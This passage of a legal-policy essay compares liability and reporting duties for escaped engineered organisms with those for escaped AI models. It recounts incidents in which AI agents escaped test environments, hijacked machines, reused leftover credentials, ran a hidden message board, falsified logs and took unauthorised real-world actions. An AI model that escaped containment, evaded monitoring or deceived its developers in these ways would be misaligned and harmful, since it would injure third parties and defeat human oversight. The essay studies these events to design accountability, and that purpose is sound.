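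A legislature could define "operator" in at least three ways. Suppose a company raises modified salmon and hires a haulier to move them. The lorry overturns, some fish get into a river, and three years later their descendants have displaced the wild salmon on an angling club's stretch of the river.

Under *control at escape*, the operator is the haulier, which had the fish when they got out. The company may be an operator too, if giving the haulier instructions counts as indirect control. Under *control at damage*, there is no operator, unless the club counts as one because it owns the stretch of river. The club would then have to deal with fish it never wanted. Under *control of the activity*, the operator is the company, because its business of raising and moving salmon led to the damage. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive also defines the operator as the person who operates or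 controls an activity.

Control at escape gives people a strong reason to keep organisms contained, and the place and date of an escape can usually be identified. But this test can put the whole burden on a small carrier for an organism that somebody else designed. Control at damage fits Japan's argument best, since a person who holds the organism can do something about it, but often nobody holds it by then. Control of the activity nearly always identifies an operator. It is less clear how many parties this test covers, because the laboratory that engineered the salmon and the customer that ordered them also had some say in what happened.

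English law answers a similar question for animals. Under section 6 of the Animals Act 1971, an animal's keeper is normally the person who owns or possesses it, and a keeper who loses the animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. A person who takes in a stray only to return it or to stop it doing damage does not become its keeper.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests using this Act as the model for a law on AI agents, with the user as keeper. A user who knew an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would answer for the resulting harm, whatever they had intended. The article adds that the analogy is limited, because if agents misbehave randomly and rarely, a user can hardly know that a particular one is dangerous.

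The user may be the wrong person to treat as the keeper of a model that escapes from a laboratory, but the rule that a keeper stays responsible until someone else takes over would be useful in any AI law. Without it, there is a gap in responsibility once the model escapes. The exception for strays would also protect a security researcher who captures a copy of an escaped model to stop it.

### Gene drives

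Gene drives are the hardest biological case. A gene drive is engineered DNA that an organism passes to more than the usual half of its offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Some researchers hope to use gene drives to stop mosquitoes transmitting malaria, either by spreading a protective trait among them or by reducing their numbers. As far as is publicly known, nobody has released a gene drive outside the laboratory.

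If salmon get out of a tank, something has gone wrong, but a gene drive that spreads to the next country may be working as its designers intended. *An Introduction to the Proceedings of the Environmental Release of Engineered Pests* describes the "seeming paradox" of trying to control who is affected by a system that must sustain its own spread to be useful. Such a system can spread as far as biology allows, regardless of national borders.

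If the operator is whoever had control at the time of escape, then in a planned release it would be the programme that released the mosquitoes. If it is whoever had control when the damage occurred, there would be no operator, because the insects that do the damage might be dozens of generations removed from any that a person had handled. If it is whoever controlled the activity, there would be several candidates. *Regulatory and policy considerations for the implementation of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* lists the developer, the registrant, the manufacturer and the implementer, and leaves open whether and how each would be liable.

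The same article explains that under a fault standard, the people who released the mosquitoes would be liable only if they had failed to assess the risks well enough for the government to make an informed decision. Otherwise the government that authorised the release would be responsible, and it might face claims from neighbouring countries as well as its own citizens.

The Cartagena Protocol's categories fit gene drives awkwardly. According to *Spatiotemporal Controllability and Environmental Risk Assessment of Genetically Engineered Gene Drive Organisms*, the protocol treats a spontaneous border crossing by modified organisms as an unintentional movement that must be reported immediately. But "unintentional" is a strange word for a crossing that the people who released the organisms expected. *Self-Spreading Biotechnology and International Law* (2022) examines whether a likely crossing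 should count as intentional. It concludes that international law is not yet ready for this kind of technology.

Gene drive scientists have proposed settling liability in advance. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, the recommendations of a scientific working group, warns that repairing harm would be complex once a gene drive had spread widely. The group wanted researchers, funders and governments to reach an understanding on liability and insurance before field testing began, and to plan and fund possible remedies for each stage of testing. *Taking stock*, a later review of how well gene drive research had followed its own principles, found that liability and redress still needed working out.

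Publishing a model's weights is also deliberate and irreversible, but the weights do nothing until someone downloads and runs them. The closer parallel is an agent that someone builds to copy itself from machine to machine.

### Who controls an escaped model?

Breakouts are the easiest kind of AI escape to deal with, because the developer never loses the weights. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI held the weights when its agents got out, could have shut the agents down while they were doing damage, and had set up the test. OpenAI would be the operator on all three readings of the term.

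Identifying the operator is harder when an outside testing firm is involved. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic controlled the model, but its contractor, Irregular, provided the environment with the open internet connection. Both companies could have prevented the escape, so both would have had some control when it happened.

When a customer's agent escapes, the business or person who deployed it controls the task and the developer controls the weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the test for whether employers are liable for their workers, which is whether they control how the work is done. It concludes that a deployer who can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has enough control. That seems right for a business that can watch its agent and switch it off, but less so once the agent has obtained passwords or started programs that the business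 does not know about.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would divide responsibility according to where the agent departed from its task. In one example, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to approach the organisers but not to commit him to a payment. Yao would have courts use the record of the interaction to find where the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. For agents that depart from their task without checking with the user, Yao draws on strict product liability and on the rule that an employer need not answer for an employee who was pursuing private business.

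Yao's method is a sensible way to apply control of the activity when an agent exceeds its instructions, as the gym-booking agent did. But an agent that escapes has almost always left its task, so the method would hold the developer responsible for most escapes, unless the user asked for the break-in.

When a model exfiltrates itself, the developer has control at the moment of escape but may have none by the time the copy does damage. The other candidates for operator are then the cloud company whose machines the copy runs on and the owner of any computer it has hijacked. They have the most direct physical control, because they can turn the machine off. But a cloud company usually does not know what its customers are running, and the owner of a hijacked computer is a victim, in much the same position as the angling club.

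A legislature could avoid blaming such people by requiring knowledge as well as power. A cloud company or computer owner would become an operator only if it knew the copy was there and left it running. The treaty doesn't require knowledge, and its list includes carriers, who may know very little about what they carry.

A thief who runs a stolen model is its operator, whether the test is who was running the model when the damage occurred or who controlled the activity. The developer had control until the theft, so a rule based on control at the time of escape would give the developer a reason to guard the weights. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes an approach by the legal scholar Anat Lior that divides liability in a similar way. Lior would identify the person behind an agent by asking who was involved, who supervised it and who could directly control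 what it did. She would place much of the liability on manufacturers, and on hackers after a security breach. She also accepts that an agent may have several principals who are jointly liable.

A person who retrains a leaked copy is more closely connected to what it does next than the original developer is, especially if the retraining removed its safeguards. Malaysia's argument about seeds also applies here. If the harm comes from an ability the model already had, such as finding flaws in software, the original developer is partly responsible.

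The table assumes that a cloud company or computer owner is an operator only if it knows about the copy.

| Type of escape | Control at escape | Control at damage | Control of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout from a developer's own test | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Breakout from a contractor's test environment | Developer and testing firm | Developer and testing firm | Developer, and the testing firm if it helped to run the test |
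| Breakout by a customer's agent | Deployer and developer | Deployer and developer | Deployer, or the developer if the agent left its task |
| Self-exfiltration | Developer | **Nobody**, unless a cloud company or computer owner knows | Whoever set the task, usually the developer |
| Theft | Developer, until the thief takes over | Thief | Thief |
| Leak, followed by retraining | Developer, and the person who leaked it | Whoever runs the retrained copy | Person who retrained it, and whoever runs it |
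| Self-propagation from published weights | Person who started the first agent | **Nobody**, unless a cloud company or computer owner knows | Person who started the first agent |

If the operator is whoever controls the model when the damage occurs, there is no operator in the two cases where copies run without anyone's permission. The other readings of "operator" always identify someone in principle, but the thief, or the person who started a self-propagating agent, may be impossible to find.

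Legal scholars describe a related gap that can exist even when everyone involved has been identified. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that existing law on harm from AI depends on how much the user controls and how much the developer can foresee. If an agent acts in ways that the user did not control and the developer could not foresee, the law may hold neither of them liable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap".

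*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers giving every AI a human owner or guardian, but concludes that both arrangements fail when no human sponsor can be found. It takes this as a reason to give an autonomous AI some default legal status. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written after the summer's escapes, likewise holds that the agents themselves could bear responsibility where tracing it further is impractical. Holding an escaped agent responsible would by itself do little for a victim, since the agent has no assets that a court could easily seize and no reason to obey an order.

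### Connecting agents to people

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a way to give AI agents both assets and identifiable owners. They begin with a story set in 2030. A family lets Claude improve its slow internet connection, and Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The Qwen agents involved no longer exist, and no one will admit to owning the Claude agent that approved the arrangement.

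The paper distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity means connecting each AI action to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. Thick identity means telling AI agents apart, so that each is a lasting unit with consistent goals. The paper treats thin identity as necessary but insufficient, because even a careful owner often cannot predict or watch everything an agent does. A legal system that could punish only the owner would be like one that could punish an employer for a murder committed by an employee, but never the employee.

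Thick identity is difficult because copies may or may not share goals. The authors compare copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one. It is unclear which case describes two copies of the same model.

Identifying the operator usually doesn't require settling what counts as one agent. It would be hard to say whether the 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were one agent or hundreds, but they all ran on OpenAI's computers, which is enough to identify OpenAI as the operator.

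Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to address both problems. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a master digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100. Every legally valid action would carry a digital signature, and a public registry would link that signature to the company and its human owners.

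The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do. Courts could hold them liable for more if they had committed fraud or given the company too little money, and a person who had negligently created a harmful AI would remain liable for that. The authors expect the arrangement to solve the problem of thick identity too. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a manager would have reason to share its keys only with agents whose goals it trusted, and companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money.

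Registration could start as voluntary, but Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require it. Their reasons are that some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never chose to deal with the AI, some agents would lie about who they were, and some businesses would prefer not to ask. Businesses would therefore have to check an agent's credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities.

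They are not very worried about exfiltrated weights, which they liken to "DNA in a test tube" because weights do nothing without computing power. They argue that a copy that left its A-corp would lose access to the company's money, and that sellers of computing power would prefer customers who could sign an enforceable contract.

This argument assumes that an escaped model has to buy its computing power, but the agents in Palisade Research's experiments got it by breaking into computers. A model small enough to run on a single hijacked graphics processor would not need a company or a bank account. The argument is stronger for the largest models, which need expensive equipment that relatively few companies provide.

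A more basic limitation of using A-corps to find the operator is that an escaped copy could act without credentials. The registry would show that the copy was unregistered but not whose it was. If investigators could establish which model had escaped, the registry might still help by showing which company had held it last. Under a rule like the one for animals, that company would remain responsible.

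One objection to the proposal is that it treats software as a person. The authors reply that it depends only on whether AIs behave as if they had goals, not on whether they have feelings. Another objection is that a deceptive AI could behave well while its A-corp made it rich, then turn on people once it was powerful enough. The authors respond that the state could see and confiscate the company's assets, that a legal way to gain resources would make breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would want to protect the system they profited from. A third objection is that AIs could come to control much of the economy, to which the authors answer that governments could tax A-corps and restrict what they do.

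Their answer on deception is the least convincing one when applied to escapes. Threatening to confiscate an agent's assets works only while the agent keeps something valuable where the state can seize it, and an agent that has decided to escape may no longer rely on such assets.

### One operator or several

The simplest way to fill the gaps in the table would be to treat the developer as the operator of every copy of its model, wherever it runs. This is called channelling. During the treaty talks, Colombia stressed the need to identify the person to whom liability would be channelled. An authority that recognised the model would know immediately whom to contact. The developer also chose how to train and guard the model, knows more about it than anyone else, and will often have more money than the other candidates. Victims would not have to wait while a developer, a contractor and a cloud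 company blamed each other.

Channelling liability to the operator would weaken everyone else's incentive to prevent harm. A testing firm that could never face a claim would have less reason to check its network settings. Article 9 of the treaty reduces this problem by preserving an operator's right to recover its costs from others, as Swiss law does for permit holders. But an operator is unlikely to recover much from an anonymous thief or a bankrupt start-up.

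Deciding which developer should pay would also be hard. If Claude leaves a copy of Qwen on a machine it has broken into, as it did in Palisade's experiments, channelling liability to the developer of the copy would make Alibaba pay for harm that began with Anthropic's model. The developer also might not be able to do anything about the copy. If an escaped model is running in another company's data centre, that company can stop it much faster than the developer can.

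The alternative is to share liability among several operators. The treaty allows this, since Article 5 refers to "the appropriate operator or operators". In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Lior said frontier labs were often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models might deserve a share when their choices contributed to the harm.

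If each operator is liable for the whole loss, as German farmers can be when any of several might have contaminated a neighbour's field, the victim can be paid before anyone divides the blame. But a cloud company that played a small part might have to pay for everything because it was the only operator with money. Cloud companies might respond by refusing to host models they had not checked, which would improve safety but could make it much harder for small developers to find a host.

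Malaysia suggested in the treaty talks that the operator under the administrative rules might be a different person from the one liable in a civil claim, which could combine the two approaches. An authority could order whoever could stop an escaped model that day to do so, whether that was the developer, a cloud company or a computer owner who had just learned of the copy. The developer would then pay first, and would remain the operator until someone else knowingly took control. It could recover money from others whose conduct had contributed.

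Theft is an awkward case for such a rule because a thief knowingly takes control of the model. If that released the developer from liability, the developer could pay nothing for its poor security. A legislature would probably want to keep the developer liable alongside the thief, at least where the developer had guarded the weights badly.

Publishing a model's weights causes a similar problem. Anyone who downloads the model and knowingly runs it takes control of that copy, so the publisher would no longer be its operator. That seems fair when the user commits a crime that any software might have helped with, but less fair when the publisher had good reason to think the model could spread by itself. For such a model, it makes more sense to agree on liability before the release, as the gene drive researchers advise, than to look for whoever is in control afterwards.

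## What must the operator do after an escape?

Once an organism has caused damage, Article 5 of the Supplementary Protocol requires the operator to inform the competent authority immediately, evaluate the damage and take response measures. The authority does not have to prove carelessness unless national law requires it. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Core Obligations*, states do not need a new statute if their existing law already imposes these duties.

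### The duties in order

Suppose the research station whose modified salmon got into a river discovers that they are displacing wild fish. It must tell the authority immediately, but the treaty does not specify whether "immediately" runs from the damage or from its discovery. An operator cannot report damage it does not know about, so in practice the duty starts at discovery. This favours operators that monitor poorly, because they discover damage later.

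Both the station and the authority must then evaluate the damage. This overlap has some value because the station knows how many fish it lost and what their engineered traits are, while the authority has no reason to play the damage down.

The operator must then take response measures, which the text published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity defines as reasonable actions to prevent, contain or reduce damage and to restore biodiversity. Under this text, the operator should first try to return the river to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent, perhaps by netting the modified fish and restocking with wild salmon of the local strain. The operator may make up for the loss with something else, such as improving a different river, only if the authority decides that this is impossible.

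The station may also have to act before there is any damage. Under Article 5(3), an operator must take response measures when the available information shows a "sufficient likelihood" of damage if nobody acts in time. The treaty does not define how likely that is. The duty to inform the authority applies only to actual damage, so a station that recaptured every fish before they harmed anything would not have to report the escape unless national law required it.

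The authority must identify the operator, make its own evaluation of the damage and decide which measures the operator should take. It can also take the measures itself, particularly if the operator has failed to, and recover the cost of both the measures and the evaluation. A state may cap the amount or set a time limit for claiming it.

The authority must give reasons for an order, and the operator must be able to have officials or a court review it. Unless national law provides otherwise, the authority can still take measures during the review, which could easily outlast several breeding seasons.

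### Warning other countries

Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol, the parent treaty, places a separate duty on governments. A government that knows of a release on its territory must notify the countries that might be affected and the Biosafety Clearing-House, the treaty's online information exchange, if the organism may cross a border unintentionally and is likely to do significant harm there. The notice should give the estimated quantity and traits of the organism, the date and circumstances of the release, the possible harm, ways to manage the risk and someone to contact. The government must also consult those countries immediately so they can decide on emergency measures.

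All this depends on the government finding out, usually from the operator. The two duties therefore work in sequence, with the operator notifying the authority and the authority notifying the foreign government.

No treaty creates such a chain for AI models. National computer emergency teams exchange warnings about malicious software across borders, mostly by custom and agreement. If a developer told a government that a model had copied itself to a server abroad, the government could pass the news on through these teams, but no rule like Article 17 would require it to. Speed would matter more than it does with fish, since the copies in Palisade Research's demonstration passed through four countries in under three hours.

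### Two escapes that nobody reversed

In 2003 the Scotts Company was testing a creeping bentgrass in central Oregon. Scotts and Monsanto had engineered the grass, which was meant for golf courses, to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Wind carried its tiny seed and light pollen out of the trial area. Researchers from the Environmental Protection Agency found that the pollen had fertilised other plants as far as 21 kilometres away.

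In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 civil penalty, the maximum the law then allowed, to settle the US Department of Agriculture's allegations that it had broken the rules for field trials. Such a penalty goes to the government, and its size does not depend on the cost of removing the grass.

The grass kept spreading, and in 2010 people found it in irrigation ditches in eastern Oregon and western Idaho, far from the first trial and close to fields where Scotts had once grown it for seed. Farmers and irrigation districts usually clear ditches with glyphosate, which this grass tolerates, and few alternatives are approved for use near water.

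In a 2015 agreement with the department, Scotts promised not to sell the grass and to help control it for a limited period, gradually moving from work on the ground to technical advice. In January 2017 the department decided that the grass was not a plant pest and stopped regulating it, over the objections of local growers and Oregon officials. It could then no longer order Scotts to do anything more about the plants. That left landowners, irrigation districts and the state with most of the long-term work.

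The United States is not a party to the Supplementary Protocol, so Article 5 never applied. If it had, an authority could have cleared the ditches and billed Scotts, which might have changed who paid. But the authority would first have had to show significant damage to biodiversity, and the clearest loss was the cost to farmers of keeping their ditches open.

The other escape involved a natural virus. In 1995 Australian government scientists were testing rabbit calicivirus, which kills rabbits within days, in pens on Wardang Island off South Australia. They hoped to use it against wild rabbits, a serious pest. By October it had reached the mainland, probably carried by insects. The scientists tried to contain it and failed. Within months it had spread over much of the country, and in some dry regions it killed most of the rabbits.

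In 1996 the government approved the virus as a biological control agent and began releasing it deliberately under the Biological Control Act 1984, which protects approved releases from lawsuits. The virus was useful to most farmers, but people who trapped rabbits for meat and fur lost income, and pet owners had to get their animals vaccinated. New Zealand refused permission to import the virus in 1997. Someone then smuggled it in, and farmers spread it themselves.

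The authorities could not recall the virus, but they could still vaccinate the animals that people wanted to keep. The equivalent for an AI model that has spread too far to delete is repairing the weaknesses it uses to break in. As with the virus in New Zealand, some people will want a copy of a capable model once it is loose, and they will work against whoever is trying to remove it.

### What a developer can do about a distant copy

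If the weights have left, the containment part of Article 5 has to mean something other than shutting down the developer's own servers.

The developer can begin by revoking every password, key and account that the model might have taken. This is quick and takes little effort, but it works only if the developer searches widely enough to find them all, as OpenAI learned on 19 July when agents got back in with leftover keys. Revoking credentials may also slow a copy that depends on a stolen cloud account, but not one running on a hijacked computer.

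Victims and cloud companies need a warning, since they can switch off or disconnect the machine the agent is running on and the developer cannot. To be useful, the warning has to list identifying details such as the addresses the agent contacts, the accounts it uses, and the names of the files it leaves. A developer can also share a checksum, a short code computed from a file, so that hosts can search for exact copies of the weights. Changing a single number in the weights changes the checksum, so this search would miss a copy that someone had retrained or compressed. There is a case for telling hosts privately before telling the public, because an agent with internet access can read a public warning.

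Preserving evidence can conflict with cleaning up, because wiping a compromised machine removes both the intruder and the traces of where it went next. OpenAI dealt with this on 5 July by taking its damaged package service offline but keeping the storage. It later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, which may at least allow the model to be tested again.

The developer normally cannot legally break into someone else's machine to delete an escaped copy. In most countries that would be the same kind of offence as the original intrusion, however good the motive. A public authority can get permission. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court order to remove malicious programs that hackers had planted on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. It deleted them remotely and tried to notify the owners afterwards, but left them to repair the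 flaw that had let the hackers in. This resembles the response measures that Article 5 lets the authority carry out itself, except that no operator was available to pay. With an escaped model, a law could require the developer to pay.

The last duty is to repair the damage. A victim may have to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire investigators and inform its own customers. The developer can do little of this itself, because few companies would want the maker of the agent that broke in to work on their systems. For AI, the duty to restore would therefore mostly be a duty to pay. Stolen data can't be restored, so the treaty's second-best option is to make up for the loss in another way, which might mean paying for fraud monitoring for the people whose records the agent took.

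### OpenAI's response, date by date

The attack on Hugging Face lets us compare these duties with what an operator actually did. The treaty does not apply to software, and no American law imposed the same duties on OpenAI. But the company was the operator on any reading of the term, and its technical report gives the dates and, in some cases, the times to the minute.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty it would raise |
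|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff trace this to the hacking test and let the test continue | Act before damage |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the package service. They take it offline, revoke credentials, rebuild it and resume testing | Act before damage |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not notice | Inform, evaluate and contain |
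| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Evaluate |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | Contain |
| 20 July | OpenAI matches stolen credentials with Hugging Face and tells it that OpenAI's models were probably responsible | Evaluate and inform |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | None under Article 5 |
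| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model's family and locks away the weights | Contain |

The decision of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight, because an agent scanning a network during a hacking test appears to be taking the test. However, the responders had also found the improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The evidence was much stronger by 5 July. Agents had created a hidden administrator account on a real internal service and installed programs that let them run commands there. OpenAI closed the routes it had found, removed the shared password from new tests and told the software's maker about the flaw. It then restarted the tests on 7 July with the same research model, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the message board's significance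 at the time.

That would probably be no excuse under Article 5(3). The treaty's duty to act early depends on what the available information indicates, regardless of who in the company had understood it. In late May, another OpenAI team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. An authority that put those facts together would have had good grounds on 5 July to order the tests stopped until somebody explained them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

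OpenAI's later response was better. Staff started shutting down the tests on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face, the victim, the following day. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, contained it and begun reconstructing it without OpenAI's help.

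Nearly eight days passed between the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's alert. A duty to report immediately after discovery would not have shortened that delay. Only better monitoring would have, and OpenAI says the system it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Under its new procedure, which is much more specific than anything in the treaty, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

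OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in a public statement on 21 July, before it had finished assessing the damage. An update a week later added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data, and that OpenAI was still notifying service owners. An early report is better than a late one even if it proves incomplete, as long as the operator has to keep correcting it.

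The statement mentions Hugging Face, the software vendor, outside advisers and OpenAI's own safety committee, but no public authority. As repair, it lists a joint investigation and access for Hugging Face to a programme that lets vetted defenders use OpenAI's models. It does not mention paying for the clean-up. OpenAI may have settled that privately, but Article 5 would have given an authority the power to settle it.

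### When a developer has to report

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents. They define "serious" differently, so a developer whose model copied itself abroad could have to report the incident to the EU but not to California.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. A code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns this into deadlines. They run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

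- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model's exfiltration of its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The provider must then update its report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

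On this timetable, OpenAI's five days would have started on 20 July. But the code may not have covered the attack, because the AI Act regulates models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale, played a small part, which might have been enough for the code to apply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But theft or exfiltration of weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death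 or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage.

An incident can also be reportable without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs, and the test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so a prosecutor could argue that this was reportable. OpenAI could reply that the falsified logs did not show an increased risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face, taken alone, would probably not have qualified.

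New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The shorter deadline helps little if the act's definition of an incident doesn't cover what happened.

The American federal government has taken a different approach. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website after the practice form it was told to fill out failed to load. Another model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, told developers to report incidents involving their models and to fix any harm. It warned that it would not accept late reports, half-hearted fixes or attempts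 to dodge responsibility, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The task force's notice is the American measure closest to Article 5, because it requires both a report and a remedy, even if no one has died. The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The notice is also not a statute, so it is hard to see what the task force could do under the notice alone if a developer refused to pay for a clean-up.

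The false police tip shows why it matters when a deadline starts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic found it in late September, and the police learned what had happened in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 15-day deadline running from discovery would not have shortened it.

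A week after the notice, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, lists ten practices, from technical controls to public disclosure. It centres on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses, which Article 5 leaves out of the duty to inform. On these definitions, OpenAI would have had a control incident by 5 July at the latest.

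The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes anything an agent does at an adversary's direction. Under this definition, a thief who runs a stolen model and tells it to attack a bank has caused an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and so has a criminal who starts a self-propagating agent. Other rules may apply, but a developer following only this part of the guidance might overlook cases in which its weights have been stolen.

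The guidance also recommends coordinating with affected parties, setting up a channel for outsiders to report problems, and verifying containment before agents resume work. OpenAI got this last step wrong on 7 July. None of these recommendations gives an injured company any rights, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

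| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline for a report | Does it require repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary Protocol, Article 5 | Significant damage to biodiversity | Immediately | Yes, and the authority can do the work and recover the cost |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident, including self-exfiltration | 2 to 15 days | No duty to repair a victim's losses, but the Commission can demand risk reduction or a recall |
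| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident, usually involving death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | No |
| White House notice | Incidents involving a developer's model | Immediately | Yes, but with no stated penalty |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents and near-misses | Voluntary | Voluntary |

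The European power to demand a recall is of limited use against an escaped model. A company can withdraw a product from sale, but it cannot retrieve weights from an unknown server, just as Scotts could not retrieve seed from a ditch. The power would be more useful against a breakout.

Shutdown rules have the same limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch bill and an AI Incident Reporting bill, and that three broader bills would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Even in a breakout, though, a developer may already be able to shut its models down. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on 27 June or 5 July but decided to let the tests continue. A useful shutdown law would therefore have to specify which warning signs oblige a developer to stop, and who may order it to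 stop if it disagrees.

### Reporting without fear of the bill

A duty to report an escape can require a company to supply evidence against itself. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies might therefore investigate less thoroughly or write less down.

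The White House seems to have taken this worry seriously. In mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. The item describes the advice as a reversal of the October warning. The advice concerned action by regulators, so it would not by itself stop a victim from suing.

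There is a good argument for leniency over penalties. Hugging Face detected the intruder in its systems itself, but a small business might never detect one, and its best hope is a developer that searches its own records and reports what it finds. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that expected a fine for each discovery would have had less reason to look.

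That argument does not extend to the cost of repair. Article 5 lets the authority recover the cost of evaluating and dealing with the damage, but the treaty sets no fine. A law on AI could also separate repair costs from penalties. It could reduce or waive the penalty for a developer that reports promptly, while still making it pay for the victim's new servers. Some developers would then stay silent to avoid the repair bill, so the law would also need a penalty for concealment, large enough to make silence more expensive than reporting.

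The law also has to specify who must report. If a customer's agent escapes, the customer may notice first while the developer has the records that explain it, and each could reasonably expect the other to call the authorities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Until legislators settle this, the safer rule would be to require any developer, deployer or user who knows of the escape to report it, and to let one full report satisfy the duty for all of them.

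## How can harm be traced to an escaped model?

Suppose a company discovers that an intruder has copied its customer records, and suspects an escaped AI model. To make the model's developer pay, the company would have to show that this particular model broke in and that the break-in caused the losses it is claiming. If someone had stolen or retrained the model in the meantime, the developer would also argue that that person's choice, not the escape, was the real cause. Losing on any one of these three issues can defeat the claim, even if the evidence on the other two is overwhelming.

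### What the treaty leaves to national law

Article 4 of the Supplementary Protocol, as published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, has one sentence on causation, which requires a causal link between the damage and the organism "in accordance with domestic law".

The treaty requires a link between the damage and the organism, so an authority does not have to prove what the operator did or how the organism escaped. But the treaty does not specify who has to prove the link, how certain the proof must be, or what happens if several organisms could have caused the damage. As with the standard of liability, leaving this open spared governments from having to agree, but it gives victims less certainty. A Swiss court may accept a strong probability, so evidence that succeeds there could fail in a country that demands more. Victims of a cross-border chain of break-ins,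 like the one Palisade Research demonstrated, could face a different test of causation in each country.

### Tracing maize and rice

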